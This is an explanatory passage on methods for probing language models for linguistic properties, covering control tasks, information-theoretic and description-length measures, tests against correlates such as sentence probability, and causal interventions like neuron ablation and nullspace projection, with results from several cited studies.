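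The method works less well for word classes with few members. English has only a handful of articles, so a probe trained without "the" has seen few examples of articles. A probe could also succeed on unseen words through other shortcuts, such as learning that words ending in "-s" are often plural. Hewitt and Liang found that their multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" and "Operations" as plural in company names, where the correct tag was singular. They suspect the probe combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name.

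Ambiguous words provide a complementary test for properties that depend on context. If "fish" is a noun in half of the test sentences and a verb in the other half, a probe that uses only the word's identity cannot be right more than half the time.

### The data-processing inequality

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between reading a property and learning it. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, which says that a calculation cannot add information about something outside its input. A model computes its activations $Z$ from a sentence $S$, so for any linguistic label $Y$,

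$$I(Y;Z) \leq I(Y;S)$$

The model computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about part of speech than the sentence does.

The inequality usually becomes an equality. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations, so no information is lost. A perfect probe would then get the same amount of information about the property from every such model, trained or untrained. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the probe's results would describe the language rather than the model.

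The argument also applies to groups of neurons. If a single neuron's activation differed, however slightly, for every word in every sentence, it would in principle contain all the information in the text. Researchers using an unlimited probe could not distinguish a useful group of neurons from a useless one. Claims about groups therefore depend on limiting the probe or the amount of training data, and so become claims about how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers need a precise definition of ease of extraction.

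### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring how much a representation adds to a simpler one. A control function $c$ replaces the activations with something less informative, such as an embedding of the word without its context. The gain is the difference in information:

$$G = I(Y;Z) - I(Y;c(Z)) = H(Y \mid c(Z)) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Researchers estimate it by training one probe on the activations and another on the simpler embeddings, then subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's.

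Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText embeddings, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty.

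| Comparison with fastText | Languages with a positive gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5 of 11 | 8.8% (Korean) |
| Type of grammatical relation | 11 of 11 | 12.2% (English) |

In theory, the gain cannot be negative, since a perfect probe could recover the word from BERT's activations and ignore the rest. But the estimate for Turkish part of speech was −4.2%. Real probes have limited training data, and the probe on BERT did not learn to extract everything that the probe on fastText could use.

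BERT's gain also depends on the baseline. FastText builds embeddings from parts of words, so it can use endings and handle rare words. When Pimentel and colleagues instead used a baseline that gave each word an embedding with no built-in similarity to others, BERT's gain for part of speech was positive in all eleven languages, from 6.9% to 31.4%. A small gain over fastText therefore means that most of BERT's information about part of speech is also available from the word itself, not that BERT contains little of it.

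They also object to control tasks. A control task removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", and the best solution to it is a lookup table that needs no learned weights. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is a fair objection to selectivity as a rule for choosing probes, but we still need to find out whether the model or the probe supplied the memorised information.

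Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between reading and learning. They rearrange the formula for a probe's expected loss:

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about the label, which makes $I(Y;Z)$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the last term small. They then show that selectivity and gain, when measured by loss, estimate the information with nearly the same error. Both errors depend on how well the probe fits the real data compared with the control data.

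The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they are not, because the word determines the label and the activations identify the word. This matters little when researchers compare probes on one representation, since the missing term is the same for all of them. It can matter when they compare layers or groups of neurons whose activations identify words with different accuracy.

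The experiments give weak support for equivalence. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlations were just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18, when they compared rankings by accuracy and by loss for a single criterion. With correlations this low, the two criteria would still often favour different probes.

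### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Randomised networks can also help separate the model's contribution from the probe's. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one, using multilayer probes for part of speech and CCG supertags. With the full set of about 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best language model on part of speech and 8 points behind on CCG supertags.

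Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An untrained LSTM has learned no grammar, but its activations still depend consistently on the current word and the words around it. To test their suspicion, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. The classifiers did better with the untrained network's activations than with those of any trained network.

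They also cut the probes' training data to 1%, or about 500 sentences. The best language model lost 2 points on part of speech and 9 on CCG supertags. The untrained network fell below all the trained ones and below the baseline of giving each word its most frequent label. With so few examples, a probe cannot memorise enough word combinations, so the trained networks' advantage becomes visible.

"Untrained" can refer to very different baselines. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe reached 97.1% on a random network that received trained word embeddings. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised all of GPT-2, and their multilayer probe reached only 47.9%. The difference may also reflect training time, since Li and colleagues trained their probes for one pass through the data.

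Li and colleagues also found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks led to opposite conclusions. They compared ordinary probes with a prompt probe, which keeps GPT-2's weights frozen and trains a sequence of artificial input tokens to make GPT-2 output the label itself.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2: part of speech | Trained GPT-2: control task | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2: part of speech |
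|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Multilayer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

The prompt probe has the lowest selectivity, which suggests it memorises the most. But on the untrained network, it barely beat the 12.58% accuracy from always choosing the most frequent tag, which suggests it learns the least by itself. Control accuracy also fell for all three probes when Li and colleagues replaced the trained network with the untrained one, to 7.66% for the prompt probe. Success on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so the probe alone cannot explain low selectivity.

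The untrained network may not be a fair test of the prompt probe either. The probe's artificial tokens work through GPT-2's layers, and random layers may stop them from having any useful effect. With the trained network, the probe learned most of the random labels, so it can memorise. Li and colleagues say that explaining the difference requires further study.

### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

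Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender has to transmit all the labels in as few bits as possible. One of their two methods, the online code, works as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, this costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label.
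2. The sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps with more data each time until the receiver has every label.

If there are $B$ blocks and the first has $m$ labels, the total length is

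$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \text{ in block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it receives the activations $x_j$.

Suppose we have 1,000 nouns to label as singular or plural. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each. If the next 300 take 0.4 bits each using a probe trained on the first 100, and the last 600 take 0.1 bits each using a probe trained on the first 400, the code is 100 + 120 + 60 = 280 bits long. For random labels, the later blocks might take 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, which makes the code 730 bits long. The code for random labels is longer even if a probe trained on all 1,000 nouns does equally well on both tasks.

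Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the word embedding before ELMo adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: part of speech | Accuracy: control task | Code length: part of speech | Code length: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
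| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This can happen because a word always has the same random label, while its part of speech may depend on the sentence. But the code for the random labels was almost twice as long, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings. In layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

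Their other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units the probe does not need. For part of speech in layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers. For the control task, it kept 272 and 260.

Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On a different dataset, the probe for part of speech was 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on a version with random weights above the word embeddings. The online code was 192 kbits long for the trained version and 294 kbits for the random one, about 53% longer. For the word embeddings alone, the code was 462 kbits long.

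A short code alone does not show that the model has computed a word's role in the sentence. Even in layer 0, the code for part of speech was about 30 times shorter than one that didn't use the activations. Researchers still need to compare a short code with the code for context-free embeddings.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use control tasks. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for a part-of-speech dataset and tested seven multilingual models using a probe with 50 hidden units. The table gives the lowest and highest selectivity among the models, using each model's best layer.

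| Language | Lowest | Highest | Model with the highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.8 | 7.6 | AfroXLMR-large |
| Swahili | 16.4 | 23.6 | AfroLM |
| Hausa | 9.8 | 26.6 | AfroLM |
| Naija Pidgin | 14.6 | 27.3 | AfroLM |
| Luganda | 18.9 | 28.0 | AfroLM |
| isiXhosa | 30.9 | 43.1 | Nguni-XLMR-large |

Aduah and Meyer attribute the low figures for Igbo to the models' training data, which included few related languages. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AfriBERTa, the model with the lowest figure, was trained on Igbo itself.

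Comparisons between languages are also risky because the control task is harder when fewer test words occur in the training data. A single isiXhosa word can contain many prefixes and suffixes, so exact word forms probably recur less often. This would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity even if the models represented every language equally well. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem. For isiXhosa, selectivity was 38.2 in XLM-R-large and 43.1 in Nguni-XLMR-large, which is the same kind of model with further training on isiXhosa and three related languages.

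Aduah and Meyer used random networks as baselines, rather than control tasks, when probing for names of people and places, which can span several words, and for the topics of news articles.

Other recent studies have adapted the control task to what the probe might memorise. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed Pythia models for properties of two- and three-token sequences, among other properties. For the sequences, their control task assigned a random value to each pair or triple instead of each single token.

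Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for a different shortcut in probes that predicted which states from a model's written-out reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising a state's position. In one control, they gave all states at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between a state and its label. All 50 of their main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for the Llama model and 0.26 for the Qwen model, so these probes must have used something besides position.

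### What each check rules out

Researchers can apply all of these checks to a chosen group of neurons by giving the probe only that group's activations. A good result rules out different explanations depending on the check:

| Check | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences | The probe fitted chance patterns in its training data | The probe memorised a label for each word |
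| Unseen words | The probe memorised a label for each word | The probe uses word endings or similarities between words |
| Control task | The probe learns arbitrary labels for words as easily as real ones | The probe memorised some words, or uses each word's usual label |
| Context-free embeddings | The word alone would have been enough for the same result | The probe memorised combinations of neighbouring words |
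| Untrained network | The input and random processing would have been enough for the same result | The trained network only makes each word's usual label easier to extract |
| Description length, compared with random labels | The real labels are as hard to learn as random ones | The real labels are easy to learn from the word alone |

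## Does the probe track the linguistic property or something that goes with it?

A probe can pass all of these checks and still predict the property from a correlate, something that usually occurs with the property in the data. Control tasks and untrained networks do not rule this out, because the model may have learned to compute the correlate.

A probe that generalises to new examples from the same source may still be tracking a correlate of the property, because those examples usually contain the same correlates. To find out which the probe tracks, researchers also need to test it on examples in which one occurs without the other.

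### Example: the subject or the nearest noun

In a constructed example, a probe receives the activations at a verb and predicts whether the verb's subject is singular or plural. All the verbs are in the past tense, like "vanished", so their form doesn't reveal the answer. In the training data, every subject comes directly before its verb, as in "The key vanished" and "The keys vanished".

The subject is then always the nearest noun as well. A probe for the subject's number and a probe for the nearest noun's number would get the same score on any amount of new data of this kind. Sentences with a second noun can separate them:

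| Test sentence | Subject | Prediction from subject | Prediction from nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet vanished | singular | singular | singular |
| The keys to the cabinets vanished | plural | plural | plural |
| The key to the cabinets vanished | singular | singular | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet vanished | plural | plural | singular |

Across all four sentences, the subject probe is 100% accurate and the nearest-noun probe is 50% accurate, no better than guessing. On the two sentences where the nouns differ in number, the nearest-noun probe scores 0%. If only 5% of the sentences in an ordinary test set had nouns that differed in number, the nearest-noun probe would still score 95%, so researchers should report accuracy on those sentences separately.

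Even a perfect score would not show that the probe tracks the linguistic property, because a probe for the first noun would also get all four right. A sentence such as "Near the cabinets, the key vanished", where the first noun is not the subject, would help distinguish the two. This kind of test rules out only the correlates that its sentences separate from the property.

### Replacing words to separate syntax from meaning

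In ordinary text, words that form a phrase usually also make sense together, so a probe for phrase structure could rely on meaning. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) tested this by making the text nonsensical while trying to keep its syntax.

Researchers replaced a third or two thirds of the words in a set of sentences. Each replacement had the same part of speech as the original word, the same grammatical relation to the word it depended on, and dependents with the same relations to it. For example, "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" became "Pierre Berry, 5,400 years old, shall join the board".

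They trained linear probes for three tasks. The first was to label the smallest phrase that contains two given words. The second was to say whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or is a phrase by itself. The third was to do the same and also name the type of phrase. The table gives results for the transformer RoBERTa and for a network with random weights above BERT's word embeddings. In each column, the training and test text are of the same kind.

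| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary text | RoBERTa, two thirds replaced | Random network, ordinary text | Random network, two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 84.4% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 48.5% |
| Position in phrase | 95.9% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Position and type of phrase | 90.7% | 81.5% | 52.0% | 50.2% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points but stayed at least 21 points above that of the random network. The probes could therefore still decode much of the information about phrases when the sentences made little sense. Accuracy may have fallen because the probes had some help from meaning on ordinary text. The replacements may also have damaged the syntax, since one altered sentence contains "did rejected".

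Probes trained on the altered, nonsensical text also worked on ordinary text, with accuracies of 78.6%, 93.6% and 85.3%. Arps and colleagues do not report the reverse test, where a probe is trained on ordinary text and tested on altered text. That test would show more directly what the ordinary probe relied on. Their method also keeps each word's part of speech, so a probe could still rely on patterns of word classes, such as articles beginning noun phrases.

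Arps and colleagues also ranked the neurons by probe weight, both for ordinary text and for text with two thirds of the words replaced. For the task of finding a word's position in a phrase, the top 10% of neurons in the two rankings shared 20.7% of their members. Two random selections would share 10%. The researchers conclude that different sets of neurons capture syntax and meaning.

This is weak evidence for separate sets of neurons. The rankings from the two altered datasets shared only 26.6% of their top neurons, although both datasets disrupt meaning. Probes trained on the top, random and bottom neurons also had similar accuracy. Many neurons could therefore substitute for one another, and a small change in the data might reorder the ranking. We would need to measure the overlap between rankings from two samples of ordinary text to see how much of the difference comes from meaning.

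### Minimal pairs and sentence probability

Grammaticality is especially hard to separate from probability. Language models learn to predict likely text, and grammatical sentences are usually more likely than ungrammatical ones. A probe that seems to detect grammaticality might therefore only detect the probability the model assigns to a sentence.

Minimal pairs, such as the nearly identical sentences in BLiMP, remove several other correlates. For example, "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" have the same topic and nearly the same words and length, so differences in word frequency or plausibility can explain little of a probe's success. But the ungrammatical sentence is usually less probable, so minimal pairs alone do not rule out that the probe tracks probability.

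*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* combines minimal pairs with a change of source. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 sentences at a time from a collection of examples in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested the probes on BLiMP's 67 datasets. The probe is very simple. Its weights are the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

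Each $\mu$ is the average of one class's activations at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Before training, the researchers subtracted from each sentence's activations the average for its punctuation mark, so that the probe could not rely on the difference between question marks and full stops.

For each dataset, one study compared 100 probes with probes trained on shuffled labels. It counted a success if the real probes were significantly more accurate, and by at least 5 percentage points on average. The probes succeeded on 9 of 67 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14m, the smallest model, and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B, the largest. For every other model, they succeeded on at least 27.

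A probe can succeed in this sense and still mislabel many sentences. In five of the models with the strongest results, successful probes for English labelled 66.6% of sentences correctly on average. The probes did better when they only had to score the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one. On that task, their accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of the model's own sentence probabilities to 6.89 points above it, and probes on larger models generally did better.

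### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

Probes could also succeed by learning a pattern specific to one grammatical rule. To test this, the same researchers trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested each probe on all 40, for 1,600 combinations per model. Leaving out combinations in which both datasets came from the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only 2.20% on average, so most of the success did not depend on having seen the same kind of error.

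Accuracy was still higher within an area than between areas, by an average of 6.64%. It was also higher when the two datasets shared more words or had more similar sentence lengths. After the researchers statistically removed the effects of these similarities, accuracy remained well above that of the shuffled-label probes. The probes thus seem to use both a signal common to many kinds of error and something more specific to their training data.

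As another control, the researchers probed the word just before the point where one sentence in each pair becomes ungrammatical. The probes failed there but succeeded from the next word onwards, so the signal appears with the error and does not come from an earlier difference between the sentences.

### Reversing the link with probability

To test whether the probe tracked probability rather than grammaticality, the researchers built training sets with grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. A probe that tracked only probability would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then do worse than guessing on ordinary test sentences.

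That did not happen. Average accuracy changed by between −3.19 and +6.12 points, depending on the model, and nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still succeeded, except in the smallest models. This is strong evidence against sentence probability as the main explanation. Sentence probability could still play a smaller role, because a 3-point drop is about a fifth of the margin over guessing for a probe that is right on two thirds of sentences.

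Wang and colleagues built a probe to separate ordinary sentences from randomly damaged ones, then tested it on sentences that people had judged. Most of the words their program inserted into the damaged sentences were probably rare, because it drew them uniformly from a list of distinct words. The probe could have used rarity to spot some of the damaged sentences, but rarity would not help much on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

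On BLiMP, the probe separated all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for sentence probability averaged over words to reduce the effect of length. Within minimal pairs, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% for probability. The probe's advantage was thus much larger in the first test, where differences in vocabulary and content also affect probability. Probability did better on some kinds of error, such as those involving ellipsis.

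The grammaticality probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 across models and English test sets, so the probe does not simply reproduce probability. But the activations do contain information about probability. A linear regression on the activations at the end of the sentence explained between 51% and 68% of the variation in probability. Giving the probe the probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its results.

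Both studies measured probability over whole sentences, so they leave open the possibility that a probe detects single unexpected words. Suppose a ten-word sentence has nine words with a log probability of −2 and one with −12, while every word in another sentence has −4. The first sentence has the higher average, −3 against −4, but it also contains the most unexpected word. A probe that detected such words would call the first sentence ungrammatical and the second grammatical, the opposite of what average probability suggests. Random insertions and agreement errors can both produce unexpected words, so a probe trained on one kind of error could also detect the other, while correlating only weakly with average probability.

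### Grammatical nonsense

Plausibility calls for a different test, because a sentence can be grammatical but implausible. Wang and colleagues used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one describes a more likely event, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Their probe was much worse than sentence probability at identifying the more plausible sentence. This suggests that the probe responds more to grammar than to plausibility, but only a score at chance would show no sensitivity to plausibility.

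The study of 25 models found some overlap between probes for grammaticality and probes for other properties. Its grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests with other labels, such as whether a sentence was plausible, true or easy to picture. Probes trained on those labels succeeded on 11.5% of grammaticality tests. By comparison, probes trained on one grammaticality dataset succeeded on 55.9% of the tests with grammaticality datasets.

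The researchers also trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs had impossible subjects or objects. If the probes responded to any kind of oddness, they would struggle to tell grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical nonsense, but their average accuracy fell by only 1.06 points.

Finally, they removed from the probe's weights $\theta$ the part that pointed in the same direction as $\phi$, the weights of a probe for one of the other labels:

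$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

For example, if $\theta = (3, 1)$ and $\phi = (0, 2)$, then $\theta' = (3, 0)$. The new probe performed about as well as the original, whether $\phi$ was the average direction for all the other labels or the single direction most similar to $\theta$. When the researchers removed the average of 26 other grammaticality probes, the new probe could no longer separate the sentences. So the method does remove information that matters, but it removes only one direction at a time, and information about plausibility may remain in others.

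### Moving between collections of learner texts

Minimal pairs are not available for every label. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed for the proficiency of people writing in a foreign language, which is labelled for whole texts on a scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, and activations from seven models designed to represent whole texts.

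They tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the texts from the combined collections and, separately, on a whole collection left out of training. They measured agreement with the official levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

The baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. For the probes, the table gives the best layer.

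| Predictor | Same collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Three length measures | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3 4B, nonlinear classifier | 0.734 | 0.468 |
| Qwen3 8B, nonlinear classifier | 0.740 | 0.473 |
| E5-Large, linear regression | 0.640 | 0.520 |

The best probes lost much of their accuracy but still beat the baseline, so "fail" in the title is slightly too strong for them. Typical probes did worse. Their average over all models, probe types and layers, calculated from the study's results, fell from about 0.59 to 0.36, and their lead over three simple length measures shrank from 0.14 to about 0.02. The linear regression on E5-Large, the easiest of the three models in the table to interpret, was the least accurate on familiar collections and the most accurate on new ones.

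Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the decline to probes that picked up language, topic and other features of each collection. Such features can help predict a text's level. In the Italian collection, 96% of the texts are at level A2 or B1, so recognising Italian narrows the likely answer to two levels. All 500 essays in one English collection answer the same question, and nearly all are at B1 or above.

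But recognising the collection does not fully explain the probes' success. Always choosing the most common level in each collection would give the right answer for 37.6% of texts, compared with 34.3% for always choosing B1. The probes must also have used differences within collections, such as the topics set at different levels or real signs of proficiency.

The study does not test these explanations separately. For five of the nine collections, leaving out the collection also removed its language from the training data. The labels were also assigned in different ways. Some come from the average of three raters, some from comparisons between pairs of texts, and some from the level of the course the writer was taking. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly could disagree with labels assigned in another way.

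### What a failed transfer shows

A probe that works on one dataset and fails on another has relied on something that does not carry over from its training data. This may be a correlate of the property, a feature of the labels, or just the cut-off between two answers. For instance, if every score were 3 points higher in the new data, the probe might label every noun "plural" even though it still ranked plural nouns above singular ones.

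The failure does not show that the model lacks the property. To see why, return to the verbs and their subjects, and suppose the activations include two neurons:

$$x_1 = y + e_1, \qquad x_2 = d + e_2$$

Here $y$ is the subject's number and $d$ is the nearest noun's number, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for $e_1$ and 0.5 for $e_2$.

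In the training data, $y$ and $d$ are always equal, so the best linear probe gives the less noisy neuron four times the weight, with a score of $x_1 + 4x_2$. It is right on 98.7% of new sentences in which the two nouns have the same number, but on only 9.0% of those in which they differ. A new probe trained on data in which $y$ and $d$ are unrelated gives $x_2$ no weight and reaches 84.1% accuracy on both kinds of sentence. The subject's number could therefore be decoded from $x_1$, but the original training data did not distinguish it from the other noun's number.

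In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B, a grammaticality probe trained on Chinese had an AUC of 0.49 on Italian, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on English reached a modest 0.59 on the same Italian sentences, so the activations contained usable information that the Chinese probe had missed. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the difference, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences.

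Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on BLiMP separated ordinary sentences from randomly damaged ones with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, while probes trained on the damaged sentences reached only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. Random damage is often easier to detect than a single wrong agreement form, so a low score may reflect a harder test, a probe that relies on something other than the linguistic property, or both. Training a new probe on part of the harder dataset and testing it on the rest would help distinguish these explanations.

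## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe that tracks the linguistic property itself still shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it.

Suppose two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. The next layer gives $x_1$ a weight of 0 and $x_2$ a weight of 5, and the model outputs "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. A probe on $x_1$ would predict grammatical number perfectly, although $x_1$ has no effect on the choice of verb.

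Barez and colleagues call information "leftover" if it remains from earlier processing and no later computation uses it. The leftover information in the example is also redundant, because $x_2$ carries the same information and the model uses that copy. Training a model to predict the next word does not directly penalise either kind of unused information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built versions of the task in which a property such as tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with rather than from learning the task.

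### Changing the model while it runs

When Durrani and colleagues set neurons to zero, BERT had already finished processing the sentence, so their results describe the probe. To learn about the model, researchers have to intervene during the run:

1. Run a sentence through the model up to a chosen layer.
2. Change the activations of the selected neurons.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the output from the changed activations.
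4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested which neurons an LSTM uses for grammatical number. The network had two layers of 650 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia. They gave it beginnings such as "the boys near the car" and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "greet" or "greets". They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 neurons switched off in turn.

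Two neurons in the second layer stood out. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Beginning of sentence | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Neuron 776 matters only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. In the hard cases, where the two nouns differ in number, switching off any other neuron did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance, which is 50%. When at most two words separated the subject from the verb, as in "the boy probably greets the guy", switching off any single neuron did little harm. With three words in between, as in "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", switching off neuron 988 reduced accuracy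 for singular subjects from 98.7% to 82%, and switching off neuron 776 reduced accuracy for plural subjects from 99.3% to 79.2%.

Lakretz and colleagues then left out the two number neurons and trained a linear probe on the other neurons' activations at the subject. They tested it at each later word, using sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The probe worked at the subject and for a few words afterwards, but around the second noun its AUC fell to zero, which means it ranked the sentences exactly the wrong way round. The other neurons now carried the number of the noun the network had just processed. Probes on the number neurons stayed accurate throughout.

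A probe applied only at the subject would detect the subject's grammatical number without using two particular neurons. But when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, the other neurons do not keep that information until the verb, and the network depends on those two neurons.

The researchers also worked out how the two neurons store number. An LSTM updates each memory cell by the rule

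$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $C_{t-1}$ is the old value, $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate new value, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If a singular subject sets the cell to −1, and $f_t$ then stays at 1 and $i_t$ at 0 until the verb, the cell still holds −1 at the verb, whatever nouns come in between. The gates of both neurons behaved roughly like this. The weights connecting each neuron to the output also separated singular from plural verb forms. Together with the effect on only one kind of subject, this makes it unlikely that the ablations simply damaged the network in general.

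### Removing the information a probe finds

An intervention can also remove the particular combination of neurons that a probe uses. For a probe with weights $w$, the formula is the one that removed one probe's direction from another's weights, now applied to the activations $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then $\tilde{h} = (1, -1)$. The probe's score falls from 4 to 0. Every other word also gets a score of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the labels.

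Removing one probe's direction from the activations may leave enough information for a new probe to succeed. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction too. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Amnesic Probing* to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

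In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report results that did not follow the order of probe accuracy. They conclude that how well a probe performs on a property need not correlate with how important that property is for the task. An easily decoded property may matter less to the model than one that is harder to decode.

The method depends on removing the whole property and nothing else. A linear procedure can leave nonlinear traces that later layers use, which makes the property look less important than it is. The procedure can also remove other information. If the directions for grammatical number also carry information about word frequency, removing them may make word prediction worse even if the model never uses number. Researchers can estimate the general damage by removing the same number of random directions.

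### Shifting neurons towards another value

Antverg and Belinkov intervened on the neurons they had ranked in multilingual BERT. Instead of only removing information, they tried to change one value of a property into another, for example masculine into feminine. For each of the top $k$ neurons, they replaced the activation $h_j$ with

$$h'_j = h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

$q_j$ is the neuron's average activation, as in their ranking, taken here for the word's current value $z$ and the new value $z'$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum coefficients from 1 to 12 and chose 8.

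If a neuron's activation averages 1.0 for masculine words and 1.5 for feminine ones, a coefficient of 8 moves a masculine word's activation from 1.0 to 5.0. This is far above the feminine average, so the method may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

An intervention can change the output without working as intended, so the researchers measured "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV), the share of all predictions that keep the original lemma (the word's dictionary form) but change the value of the property. In an intervention on tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts. A change to "make" does not count because the tense is the same, and neither does a change to "prepared", because the lemma is different.

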